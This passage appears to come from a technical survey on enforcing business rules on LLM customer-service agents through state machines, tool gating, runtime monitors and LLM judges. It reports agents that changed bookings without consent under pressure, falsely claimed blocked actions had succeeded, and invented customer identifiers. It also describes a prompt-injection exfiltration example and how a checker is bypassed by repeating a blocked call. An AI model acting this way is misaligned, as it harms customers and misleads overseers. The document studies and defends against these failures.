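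Calling transfer always leads to Handoff. The model can write anything to the customer in every state except Asked, where the software sends a prewritten question that names the reservation. The cancel tool takes no arguments and cancels that reservation, so the model can't cancel a different one.

To check the explicit-yes rule, the engineer deletes the arrow from Asked to Confirmed, which represents the customer's yes, and searches for every state still reachable from Start. The search follows every tool each state offers and every result the tool could return. It reaches Found, Eligible, Asked, Unchanged and Handoff, but never Confirmed or Cancelled. So every route to a cancellation includes a yes to the prewritten question.

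The search covers every tool choice the model could make, including those of a model trying to cancel without permission, so the rule holds for any model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes this approach as embedding the LLM as a "non-deterministic oracle". The rule still holds if the provider silently updates the weights, if somebody rewrites the system prompt, or if a customer talks the model into skipping the question. By contrast, the tool built by Gross and colleagues had to query a particular model in every state, and its results applied only to that model.

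*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of check. It extracts the graph from the source code of an agent built in any of four common frameworks. To test whether a person must approve every use of a sensitive tool, it removes the approval steps and searches for a path that still reaches the tool. Any path it finds is a counterexample. Verification took less than a second on graphs of up to 5,000 nodes. In a benchmark of 18 workflows that the researchers wrote, 55% broke a rule requiring human approval, though this doesn't measure how common the fault is in real products. The researchers treat whatever the LLM generates as untrusted and do not try to prove that it is true.

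The proof depends on the surrounding software. If the model also had a general tool for editing the database, it could remove the reservation without calling `cancel`.

The guarantee also covers only what the agent can't do. In the original table, a yes at Confirm1 always led to Cancelled. Here the model can still transfer the customer after a yes, or write about baggage instead. The software could restore the old behaviour by cancelling the reservation as soon as the customer says yes, but then the model would no longer make that decision.

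The six-turn rule fails for a similar reason, since the model could call find_reservation forever. Limiting the customer's turns wouldn't stop this, so ordinary code also has to limit the tool calls between turns.

### Who changes the state

The argument also depends on the software, not the model, deciding when the customer has said yes. Earlier systems often left such decisions to an LLM because their designers had other aims.

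*StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used state machines to make LLMs better at tasks such as querying a database. The states include exploring the tables, writing a query, verifying the result and handling an error. The program decides when to change state by looking for fixed text, such as an error message, or by asking an LLM whether the problem is solved. It also stops after a maximum number of transitions. With GPT-3.5, StateFlow solved 63.7% of the database tasks, compared with 50.7% for ReAct, a standard method in which one long prompt guides the whole process. It cost about a fifth as much, mainly because each state needs only a short prompt. As *PolicyGuide* (2026) notes, such systems are mainly designed to carry out a workflow faithfully, not to prevent an agent from breaking a policy.

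*SHERPA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets either fixed rules or an LLM choose the next transition, but only from those available in the current state. The paper tests this on programming, naming the classes in a software design, and answering questions about a scene. The state machine beat direct prompting in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task. The smaller GPT and Qwen models always benefited, but the larger ones benefited in only three of six cases. This suggests that accuracy will become a weaker reason for using state machines as models improve, but the restriction on what the agent can do is useful however good the model is.

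An engineer can still prove properties of a state machine in which an LLM decides some transitions, by assuming that the LLM might decide either way. If an LLM judged when to move from Asked to Confirmed, the search would have to allow that move after any answer, so it would find a route to Cancelled in which the user never said yes.

Salesforce's Agentforce platform, in general use since February 2026, lets developers attach a condition to each tool, and removes the tool from the model's list while the condition is false. In Salesforce's bank-transfer example, the transfer tool isn't on the model's list until code has checked the accounts, the limit and the balance. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variables that these conditions check.

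The platform doesn't always run code when developers might expect, though. Code in a block called before_reasoning runs when the customer writes and again after every tool call. If the airline counted customer turns there, a customer whose first two messages each led to two tool calls would have used up all six turns. Another block, after_reasoning, is meant for checks once the model has responded, but the platform skips it when the model shows a tool's output directly to the customer. An engineer who proves a rule about the design still has to make sure that the platform executes that design.

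### Concordat's protocols

Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library that turns tool gating into a general method and tests it with difficult customers. The developer writes an agent as a Python class and marks each tool with the state in which it is legal and the state it leads to. From these marks, the library builds a protocol (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *F*, δ):

- *S* is a finite set of states, *s*₀ is the initial state and *F* is the set of final states.
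- *A* is a finite set of actions.
- δ takes a state and an action and returns the set of states that could follow. The tool's result, for example, may determine which one does.

The actions allowed in a state are those for which δ is defined. The library accepts a protocol only if it passes five checks:

1. There is at least one final state.
2. Final states allow no actions.
3. Every allowed action leads to at least one state.
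4. Every state can be reached from the initial state.
5. Every state can reach a final state.

The last check rules out dead ends. If the airline added a state for disputed refunds and forgot to give it an exit, the library would reject the protocol and name the state. But the check shows only that a route to an outcome exists, and the model might never take it. A protocol that offered the cancel tool in Start would pass all five checks, so the airline has to check the explicit-yes rule separately.

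While the agent runs, the library passes the model only the tools allowed in the current state. It disables parallel tool calls, so the model can't choose a second action before the first has changed the state. If the model names a tool that isn't on the list, the library returns an error without running anything. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi therefore added a note to the prompt explaining that tools appear step by step, and each tool result now ends with a list of the actions currently allowed. Some steps can also be reserved for people, so that the model can request a decision but not make it.

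The library also checks extensions. Suppose a compliance team writes the airline's basic agent and another team adds features. For every possible run of the extended agent, the library ignores the actions the basic agent doesn't have and checks that what remains is a run the basic agent allows. In Sikaroudi's example, somebody adds an instant_refund tool that skips identity checks and approval, and the library rejects it and reports the route it should have taken. This restores part of the guarantee that edits have local effects. However, the check compares the names of states and actions and doesn't inspect the code inside a tool, so a new tool called add_note that secretly cancelled reservations could pass.

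### Customers who push back

Sikaroudi tested the method on the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench. The gated agent had two states, *chatting* and *confirmed*. It could look things up in either state, but could change the database only in *confirmed*. A customer message containing "yes", "yep" or "yeah" moved the agent to *confirmed*, and any other message moved it back to *chatting*. The standard agent always had access to all its tools and was instructed to get an explicit yes.

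τ-bench's simulated customers readily say yes, so Sikaroudi told them to be in a hurry. The first time the agent asked them to confirm a change, they pushed back, for instance with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." If it asked again, they said yes. An agent could therefore complete every task properly by asking twice.

| Model | Agent | Tasks passed | Unconfirmed changes | Runs with an unconfirmed change |
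|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 112 of 128 | 50 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gated | 105 of 128 | 0 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 20 of 50 | 26 | 13 |
| gpt-4.1 | Gated | 22 of 50 | 0 | 0 |

The standard agents broke the rule in about a quarter of their runs. In one, the customer wanted to downgrade a family's flights and pushed back when asked to confirm. The agent responded by making a new booking the customer had never requested. The gated agent said it needed a clear yes, got one, and made the single correct change.

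The difference in violations is statistically significant for both models (*p* = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for Haiku and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for gpt-4.1, by Fisher's exact test). The Haiku p-value treats all 128 runs as independent, although they come from three passes over the same 50 tasks. With cooperative customers, Haiku's standard agent made every change directly after an explicit yes, so a test without pressure would have made the instruction look sufficient. Haiku is a small model and gpt-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the strongest current models may resist pressure better.

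τ-bench's own scoring missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku pass, the standard agent made an unconfirmed change in 13 tasks, and eight of them still received full reward because the database ended in the expected state.

Gating did not significantly change how often the agents succeeded (*p* = 0.17 with Haiku and 0.80 with gpt-4.1, by McNemar's test, which compares paired results). With Haiku, 13 runs succeeded only with the standard agent and six only with the gated one. With gpt-4.1, seven succeeded only with the standard agent and nine only with the gated one. Gating may still have made the Haiku agent less useful, since the gated version passed 5.5 percentage points fewer runs.

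Most of that loss came from transferring customers to a person. In 11 of the 13 runs that only the standard agent passed, the gated agent transferred the customer after repeated refusals, while the standard agent broke the rule and made the change. Before testing gpt-4.1, Sikaroudi added instructions that pushback is neither a confirmation nor a reason to transfer. The gated gpt-4.1 agent then transferred seven customers, compared with 11 for the standard agent. The model and the instructions changed together, so the improvement may not be due to the instructions.

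The gate can't prevent unnecessary transfers, because a transfer is always legal, so the airline has to measure how often its agent gives up.

### Showing, instructing and enforcing

A less restrictive approach is to track the state outside the model and just tell the model what that state is. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) compared this approach with enforcement in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* In their test, a simulated user gives the agent a project plan, then asks for its steps out of order over 44 turns and cancels one of them. Some messages are traps, such as one that mentions a finished step without asking the agent to redo it. An attempt succeeds only if the agent carries out every step correctly and falls into no trap.

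The experiment compared four versions of the agent. The first had only the conversation, and the second also had an accurate checklist. The third received an instruction each turn (such as "already done"), and the fourth received the instruction and had a gate that refused illegal actions. Each success rate in the table is based on 128 attempts at plans of ten steps.

| What the agent received | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn | Qwen3.6-35B |
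|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 38% | 80% | 25% |
| Accurate checklist | 55% | 80% | 32% |
| Instruction each turn | 84% | 88% | 68% |
| Instruction and gate | 98% | 95% | 98% |

The checklist helped less than one might expect. In one attempt, the agent noted that a step was already marked as done and then repeated it. Reasoning before each turn reduced the differences so much that no neighbouring rows in that column differ significantly. With the gate, both models did well. A program that simply attempted every request would have scored 99%, so the last row mostly measures the gate, which illustrates the argument about any model.

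*FlowAgent* tried a similar combination in 2025, with controllers that first advise the model which steps are unavailable and then refuse illegal ones. When customers made unexpected requests, advice raised the success rate on one dataset from 43.8% to 55.7%, and refusals added only another 1.6 percentage points. On a different dataset, advice added less than one point and refusals added more than eight. Advice sometimes provides most of the benefit, but it can't guarantee that the model will avoid illegal steps.

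Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from the airline policy in τ²-bench. It raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%, although showing the model the state without the gate achieved 52%. The gate reduced the share of conversations with a wrongful change to the database from 54% to 35%. None of the remaining wrongful changes broke a rule that the gate enforced. The smaller model rarely attempted forbidden changes, so the gate made no difference to it.

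Enforcement hurt performance on PM-Bench, where the agent has to recognise from free text when it is time to act. The gate there relies on the agent's own model to make that judgement in a separate call. For the smaller model, enforcing the judgement lowered the score from 63% to 55%, partly because the gate blocked actions that were due. A gate is well suited to the airline's fare rules if the database records everything they depend on, but would be much less suitable for a rule that allows refunds for "compassionate reasons".

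### What counts as a yes

In Sikaroudi's experiment, the gate and the measurement used the same test for whether the customer had said yes. The gated agent was therefore certain to score zero violations, so the useful evidence is that the standard agents did commit violations and that task success was similar. Sikaroudi read the customer messages that preceded 49 of the flagged changes. In all but two cases, the customer pushed back or confirmed nothing. In the other two, the customer said "go ahead", which the policy arguably doesn't accept as a yes.

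A keyword is a crude test of consent. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one". It would also accept a yes to a different question, such as whether the customer is travelling alone, because the two-state protocol doesn't record what the agent asked. The airline's table avoids this second problem because it accepts a yes only in reply to the prewritten question, but it still needs some way to recognise a yes.

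An LLM would understand "yes, but not that one" much better than a keyword search, but it would still make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes using a gate in which an LLM matched each request to a step in the plan. When another model reworded the requests, matching accuracy fell from 100% to about 97.6%, or roughly one mistake per 44-turn attempt. The success rate with the gate fell from 100% to 78%. With instructions alone, it fell from 92% to 58%, because the agent followed confidently worded instructions about the wrong step.

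If the software fails to recognise "go ahead" as consent, the customer only has to answer one more question, but if it accepts "yes, but not that one", the customer may lose a reservation. The airline should therefore use a strict test for consent, or replace typed consent with a button, which Sikaroudi recommends for real deployments. With a button labelled "Cancel this reservation", shown below the flight details from the database, the software doesn't have to interpret the customer's words. The explicit-yes rule then concerns what the customer pressed, and the proof covers it completely. Customers can still press the button without reading it, just as they could say yes to the old telephone system without listening.

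### What the replies claim

A gate on tools doesn't restrict what the model writes, so in the Eligible state the model can still tell the customer that it has cancelled the reservation. Refusing an action can even lead to such a message. When Zhang and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen model, the gate refused 86 actions, and in 70 of those cases the agent's reply read as though the action had been completed. The software had sent the agent notice of the refusal only on the next turn. When it sent the notice in the same turn, none of 89 refusals led to a false report. This change is easy to make, but it relies on the model to report the refusal accurately.

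FlowAgent partly addresses this by treating some replies as steps with their own preconditions. In its hospital example, the agent can't use the step that announces an appointment until it has called the booking tool. If a user says "Just tell me the result of the appointment" before then, the controller blocks the announcement. But the agent can answer unrelated questions at any time. The controller checks the type of reply, not each sentence in it, so the model could still mention a non-existent appointment while answering a question about parking.

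The airline can at least make the important messages reliable. When the conversation reaches the Cancelled state, the software can send a prewritten confirmation with details from the database, and it can show the reservation's current status beside the chat throughout. If the model wrongly writes that a reservation is cancelled, the customer can see the contradiction.

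## Can formal rules be enforced while the conversation runs?

An airline that doesn't want to rebuild its generative agent around a table of states can instead add a runtime monitor, a separate program that follows the conversation and checks each event against a written rule. The monitor checks only the conversation that is happening, so it doesn't have to search the 10⁶⁰⁰ conversations a customer could start. If it can stop a forbidden action before the action takes effect, the rule holds in every conversation, whatever the model does.

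### From a rule to a monitor

Runtime verification starts with a rule written in a formal language, which a program compiles into a monitor. The running system sends the monitor a stream of events, and the monitor returns a verdict after each event.

Engineers often write rules about order in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to ordinary logic:

- X *p* means that *p* holds at the next event.
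- G *p* means that *p* holds at every event from now on.
- F *p* means that *p* holds now or at some later event.
- *p* U *q* means that *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds at every event before that.

A first attempt at the airline's rule might be

(¬cancel U yes) ∨ G ¬cancel

In words, either no cancellation happens before a yes, or no cancellation ever happens. This looks right, but a single yes satisfies it for the rest of the conversation. A customer could agree to cancel, change their mind in the next message, and lose the reservation anyway. A stricter version is

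¬cancel ∧ G (X cancel → yes)

Under the formula, a conversation can't begin with a cancellation, and every cancellation must come immediately after a yes. The formula assumes that the monitor receives only three kinds of event. "Yes" means the customer accepted a confirmation question naming the reservation, "other" is any other customer message, and "cancel" is a call to cancel_reservation. The software runs one copy of the monitor for each reservation, so agreeing to cancel one trip doesn't authorise cancelling another.

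The formula compiles into a monitor with three states:

| State | yes | other | cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consent (start) | Consent | No consent | Violated |
| Consent | Consent | No consent | No consent |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

The monitor represents the unconfirmed $8,872 cancellation that Lin and colleagues found as an "other" followed by a "cancel", a sequence that leads to Violated. If the software checks the monitor before running the tool, it can refuse the call, so the cancellation never happens and the monitor stays in No consent. Each check takes one table lookup, however long the conversation is.

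Refusing the call gives the same guarantee as tool gating, which would have removed cancel_reservation from the model's list of tools in advance. But the airline can attach a monitor to an agent it didn't design, and can add or change a rule without modifying the agent.

### What a monitor can and can't force

Blocking works for the explicit-yes rule because every violation first occurs at a tool call, which the software can withhold. The software can also withhold the agent's messages, but it can't block what the customer says or stop time from passing.

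A monitor can never declare a violation of a liveness property, such as the rule that every cancellation a customer confirms is eventually carried out, because the cancellation could always still happen later. Monitors therefore need a third verdict, "inconclusive", besides true and false. Blocking can't enforce such a rule either, because it only removes events and can't make the model call a tool.

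Blocking can't enforce the six-turn limit either, although the limit is a safety property. If the agent does nothing after the customer's sixth message, there is no action to block. The code that counts the turns has to make the transfer itself. It can do this without help from the model or the customer, but it couldn't obtain a yes from the customer that way.

The timing of the checks also matters, and *PolicyGuide* includes a theorem on when they must run. Here, a conversation is valid if the agent could still complete it in line with the policy. A perfect checker that can stop any action it examines keeps every conversation valid if and only if it runs before every event that could be the agent's first departure from the policy. If it skips one of these events, the agent can break the policy in a way that nothing later in the conversation can undo.

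A checker that examines only database changes can enforce the explicit-yes rule, but it can miss violations of a rule in τ²-bench's telecom policy that requires the agent to verify that a bill is paid before telling the customer so. An agent breaks that rule by sending a message, and there may be no later database change for the checker to examine.

### Monitors for chatbots with prewritten replies

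*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) applied runtime verification to chatbots that classify what the user wants and choose a prewritten response. It extended Ferrando, Gatti and Mascardi's (2023) system for Rasa chatbots and added a version for Dialogflow, a cloud-based chatbot framework. The researchers knew of no earlier studies, apart from their own group's, that monitored conversations between people and chatbots in this way.

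The framework places a wrapper around the component that decides what the chatbot does next. The wrapper consults an external monitor twice in each turn:

1. It sends the user's intent and any details, such as a position. If the verdict is true or inconclusive, the chatbot chooses an action.
2. It sends that action before carrying it out. If the verdict is again true or inconclusive, the chatbot proceeds.

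After a false verdict at either point, the chatbot explains the problem and waits for the user's next message.

The test case was a chatbot that adds, removes and moves robots on a simulated factory floor at the user's request. A user mustn't place a robot in an occupied spot or too close to another robot, or remove one that doesn't exist. The chatbot mustn't report coordinates for an object that hasn't been added. Whether a message is acceptable depends on what has happened so far, so a filter that checks each message separately couldn't enforce these rules.

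In Rasa, several policies score the possible next actions, and the highest-ranked policy determines which one the chatbot takes. The wrapper is one more policy, so developers don't have to modify Rasa. They can also use the same monitor to test the chatbot before launch by feeding it sentences from a file.

Gatti and colleagues left generative chatbots to future work. Their monitor receives an intent and its details, not the user's words, so it inherits every mistake the classifier makes.

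### Rules about what influenced an action

A generative agent's tool calls are already structured events, which makes them easy to monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* presents FORGE, which checks them against rules in Datalog, a logical language that originated in database research. The airline's rule might read:

`Deny(a) :- Cancel(a), not HasYes(a).`

A Datalog rule can block a cancellation if the recorded facts don't include a yes for it. Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so a missing record leads to a refusal. On a finite set of facts, evaluation always finishes and gives one answer.

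FORGE also records which events may have influenced which others. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing a hidden instruction to email out internal data. It then reads a confidential file and tries to send an email. Sending email is usually harmless, so a rule about that tool alone would block too much or too little. A Datalog rule can use FORGE's record to block only emails that may have been influenced by both an untrusted document and confidential data, through any number of intermediate steps.

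The guarantee holds however the model behaves, but only if the software intercepts every relevant action, the recorded facts are accurate, the written rules match what the company wants, and no permitted action can tamper with the monitor.

The weak point in a conversation is the accuracy of the facts, because something has to decide that HasYes is true. According to Kang and colleagues, the published airline policy for PCAS, an earlier version of the system, did this by searching messages for words on handmade lists, which fails when customers phrase things differently. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) avoids the problem for sensitive tools. Its software scans the code an agent has generated and pauses for explicit approval if it finds a call to such a tool.

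An LLM can also supply the facts. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses one to translate each utterance into operations such as "observe" or "revise". An ordinary program then keeps a record of which claims depend on which others. If a customer says that their flight was delayed and later corrects this, the program finds every recorded conclusion that depended on the delay. The researchers tested the system on streams of facts, 35–40% of which were later replaced. When the benchmark supplied the updates in structured form, accuracy on simple questions rose from 46–95%, depending on the model, to 94–98%.

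He et al. prove that their program finds every recorded dependent of a withdrawn claim and nothing else. The proof doesn't cover the LLM's translation. If the LLM fails to record "actually, keep the booking", the map will still show a valid request to cancel.

### Generated code, a logic solver or another LLM

Several checkers from 2025 and 2026 deal specifically with company policies for customer-service agents. They differ mainly in what makes the decision.

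ToolGuard, which Zwerdling and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses an LLM to turn the policy into Python code in advance. During the conversation, the code checks the agent's tool call before it runs and returns a fixed error message if the call breaks a rule. The LLM plays no part in this decision, so the same call with the same data always gets the same answer.

Solver-aided checking, from Winston, Winston and Just in 2026, translates the policy into logical constraints and passes them to Z3, a program that determines whether a set of constraints can all hold at once. Suppose the airline allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking or with travel insurance:

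cancel → (hours ≤ 24 ∨ insured)

If the agent proposes to cancel an uninsured reservation after 30 hours, the constraints contradict each other and the checker rejects the cancellation. A solver is particularly useful when many conditions interact, because nobody has to work out all the combinations by hand.

Both methods are well suited to rules about fares, dates and passenger numbers. Kang and colleagues describe them as checking only a tool call's arguments, but in another paper, *PolicyGuide*, they acknowledge that both can use the conversation history. This matters because a call's arguments alone don't give a program enough information to check about two thirds of the 43 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy or any of the 28 in the retail policy.

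Kang and colleagues propose PolicyGuard, a checker that uses a second LLM. Whenever the agent tries to change the database, this LLM receives the whole conversation, the company policy and a checklist for the tool being called. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it also sends the agent feedback on what is missing, such as the customer's confirmation.

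The table shows pass^4 (success in all four attempts) for the 50 airline tasks.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked legitimate changes. On the 26 tasks that required a change, Claude's pass^4 fell from 50% to 19%. These results come from the team that developed PolicyGuard, a competing method, and several of PolicyGuard's gains for individual models are too small to be statistically certain.

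In a further experiment, the researchers removed the dialogue from the input to a simpler version of PolicyGuard, and the agent failed all 104 runs that required a change. With the dialogue included, it succeeded in 26% of them. The checker needs the dialogue to confirm that the customer agreed to a cancellation, which is part of what makes the cancellation proper.

### Guiding the whole procedure

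PolicyGuard acts only when the agent attempts a database change. That is often too late in the telecom tasks, where the agent may never change the database. It has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change, and then check whether the fault has gone. In the telecom policy and its support manual, 27 of 50 requirements specify the order of steps in this way, compared with two of 43 in the airline policy.

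PolicyGuide therefore checks the agent's progress before each reply. An LLM first compiles the policy into a graph, in which each node states an action and a condition for considering it done. The researchers compared each graph with the policy by hand. During the conversation, whenever the customer writes, a second LLM carries out the following steps:

1. It compares the customer's requests with the ones on record, adds new requests and drops abandoned ones.
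2. For each request, it starts at the recorded node and checks whether the conversation satisfies the condition there. If so, it follows the matching arrow and checks the next node.
3. It stops at the first node whose condition isn't satisfied, and turns the missing step into an instruction for the agent.

Ordinary code stores each request's position in the workflow and works out which database changes it currently permits. The checker may take the customer's choices and consent from their messages, but it may take facts about eligibility only from tool results. If the agent attempts a change the workflow doesn't permit, the software removes the call and runs the checker again.

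With GPT 5.4 as both agent and checker, pass^4 was as follows:

| Domain | No checker | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Mean | 42% | 46% | 62% |

Most of the improvement is in telecom, as one would expect if the benefit comes from keeping track of long procedures. The differences between PolicyGuide and PolicyGuard in the other two domains could easily be due to chance.

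The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. In one version, the agent had the graph in its own prompt but no checker. Another version kept the checker but gave it the policy text instead of the graph. The retail and telecom figures below cover 40 tasks each, so they differ from those above.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
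| Graph in the agent's prompt | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
| Checker with policy text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Checker with graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

Neither the graph nor the checker helped much alone, and giving the agent only the graph considerably lowered its retail score. FlowAgent scored 35.0% on the telecom tasks with the same graph converted to its format.

A separate audit of the telecom conversations checked the order of the steps as well as the final result. The agent reached the right outcome by a correct procedure in 56% of runs with PolicyGuide, 18% with no checker and 13% with PolicyGuard.

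The checker cost $0.34 to $0.56 per conversation, and conversations took five to six times as long, a delay that would matter more to an airline than the cost.

### Why an LLM judge gives improvement, not proof

*PolicyGuide* describes its method as "not a guarantee". The airline's checker is itself an LLM and can mistake "yes, but not that one" for consent. If the agent wrongly attempted a cancellation in 2% of conversations and the checker missed 5% of these attempts, the airline would wrongly cancel about 1,000 reservations per million conversations, compared with 20,000 without the checker. That would be a large improvement, but the airline would have to estimate the remaining failure rate by testing.

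The software also doesn't always enforce the checker's decision. It intercepts the first unauthorised change after each customer message, then lets later ones through until the customer writes again. The designers wanted to give the agent a chance to correct itself without getting stuck, but an agent that immediately repeats the call will succeed. If the checker fails because of a technical error, the conversation continues without it.

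The checker normally runs only after the customer writes something. If the agent departs from the policy between two checks, for instance by giving a wrong instruction after looking something up, the coverage theorem no longer applies.

Manipulative simulated customers who made false claims about their eligibility succeeded in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, compared with 20% with no checker.

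The airline can combine the two approaches. A monitor written in ordinary code can block every cancellation that lacks a recorded confirmation, however many times the agent tries, and an LLM can judge the requirements that can't be written as formulas. If the customer confirms by pressing a button, the explicit-yes rule would no longer depend on the LLM's judgement. The paper suggests both persistent blocking and formal monitors for deployments that need stricter control.

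### Can anyone translate the policy correctly?

A monitor enforces the formula it receives, even if the formula doesn't mean what the company intended. Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and formal logic takes training, so they may want an LLM to do the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey of 38 studies, calls this translation the field's main bottleneck. It cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations had the right meaning.

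*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could translate descriptions of simple planning problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, into the formal language PDDL. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were valid PDDL and 94.4% described a problem that a planning program could solve, but only 24.8% described the same problem as the original text. The best result on this last measure, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, an open-weight model, after training on the task.

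Earlier tests often accepted a translation if a planner could solve it. Zuo and colleagues instead wrote an algorithm that determines whether two PDDL files describe the same problem, which exposed many more errors.

The low scores are weak evidence of how well models would handle an airline's policy today. The models date from 2024, the texts described blocks and robots, and some of the errors were matters of convention. For example, the models often assigned types to objects in domains that didn't use types, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored this. The survey grades its evidence for the 24.8–34.2% claim "Very Low", the lowest grade, meaning the true figure is likely to be substantially different.

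In a newer study, *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) found much better results. They had LLMs translate plans and their goals into a formal model and an LTL formula, then used a model checker to determine whether each plan was valid. The table compares the accuracy of this method with that of asking the LLM directly whether the plan was valid.

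| Model | Unusable translations | Accuracy with model checker | Accuracy when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.6% | 52.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

The accuracy figures for the model checker leave out the unusable translations. If these count as errors, GPT-5's accuracy falls to about 89%. The improvement from one model to the next is still very large, and the strongest current models probably do even better.

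But a correct verdict doesn't prove that the plan was translated correctly. Ramani and colleagues found cases in which GPT-5's formal model passed the check without fully reflecting the original plan. Both models also did better without the formal step. For a single question about a single plan, translation into logic only added opportunities for error.

The airline is in a better position because it translates each rule once and uses the result in every conversation, so specialists can spend hours on the 43 requirements. The faulty first formula for the explicit-yes rule is valid LTL, and all 25 conversations of the finite-state service satisfy it, so replaying them wouldn't reveal the problem. Specialists can look for such mistakes systematically if two people translate the rule independently and a program compares the resulting monitors, printing a trace that one accepts and the other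 rejects. Here it would print "yes, other, cancel", in which the customer agrees, says something else and then loses the reservation. Someone at the airline who knows no logic can decide whether to allow that.

Translating the policy into formal rules can also expose gaps in it. For example, the τ²-bench airline policy doesn't specify whether a cancellation requires the user's confirmation, and only the airline can decide that.

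### Does blocking bad actions lead to good service?

Even a correct rule might do little good if the agent can't recover from a refusal. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that a checker intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, but in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks succeeded without a violation. The survey calls this the most consequential finding from any single study it covers.

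The experiment used two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on the airline and retail tasks of the original τ-bench. In the main version with a checker, the same model took turns as planner, agent and checker, and the checker's prompt included the safety rules. When the checker rejected an action, the agent could revise it up to three times. After that, the software accepted the last proposal, even if it was still forbidden.

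The checker stopped 94% of forbidden proposals with GPT-OSS-20B in retail. The table compares the agents with and without the checker. "Safe success" means that the agent completed the task without breaking any rules.

| Model and domain | Success, no checker | Safe success, no checker | Success, checker | Safe success, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
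| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

The safe success rate (SSR) was never lower with the checker than without it, so these numbers don't support the survey's description of the finding as "Enforcement reduces SSR". The agents almost never completed a task safely without the checker, and adding it barely helped. The versions with a checker used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens.

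The main cause was invented data. In one retail task, a customer hesitated to give identifying details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool found an account, and the agent completed the task for full reward. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7% of retail conversations contained an invented identifier or something similar. The checker can hardly have intercepted 94% of these, so it probably failed to recognise most of them as violations.

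Fixing this fault requires a better rule more than a better way to recover from blocking. Sah and colleagues propose checking in code that each identifier appeared in an earlier tool result. Details the customer supplies, such as a name and postcode, would have to appear in one of the customer's messages. Both requirements are safety properties about recorded events, so a monitor can enforce them without an LLM.

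Nobody had independently replicated the study when the survey appeared, and the survey grades this evidence "Very Low" too, as it does for seven of its nine principal claims. Two other benchmarks mentioned in the survey show a similar gap between avoiding forbidden actions and completing tasks safely. On one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying all the safety constraints, but that benchmark study didn't test a checker that blocks actions.

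ToolGuard provides better evidence that blocking can harm service, because it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^4 on the airline tasks from 72% to 58%. PolicyGuard also blocked actions but raised the score to 78%. Its messages to the agent specified what was missing, whereas ToolGuard returned a fixed message. The two systems also have access to different information, so the messages may explain only part of the gap.

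Agent-C, a 2025 system described in the survey, goes further and replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one. It uses a logic solver during constrained decoding, so the model can't finish writing a call that breaks an ordering rule. With GPT-5, the share of runs that obeyed the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. For the airline, Agent-C could replace a premature cancellation with the confirmation question.

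## What happened when health chatbots became generative?

An airline can prevent a wrongful cancellation by blocking a tool call, but a health chatbot often has no tool call to block, because its replies are the treatment and a bad sentence can do harm by itself. Tessa, a chatbot for preventing eating disorders, began with prewritten replies, and generated ones were added later. The scripted version is unusually well documented.

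### Tessa as a script

University researchers built the chatbot Tessa on the platform of X2AI, a company later renamed Cass. Tessa led women at risk of an eating disorder through an introduction and eight conversations on subjects such as media images, exercise and bingeing. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), the version the researchers studied could use only a limited number of prewritten responses. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team, said that by design "it couldn't go off the rails".

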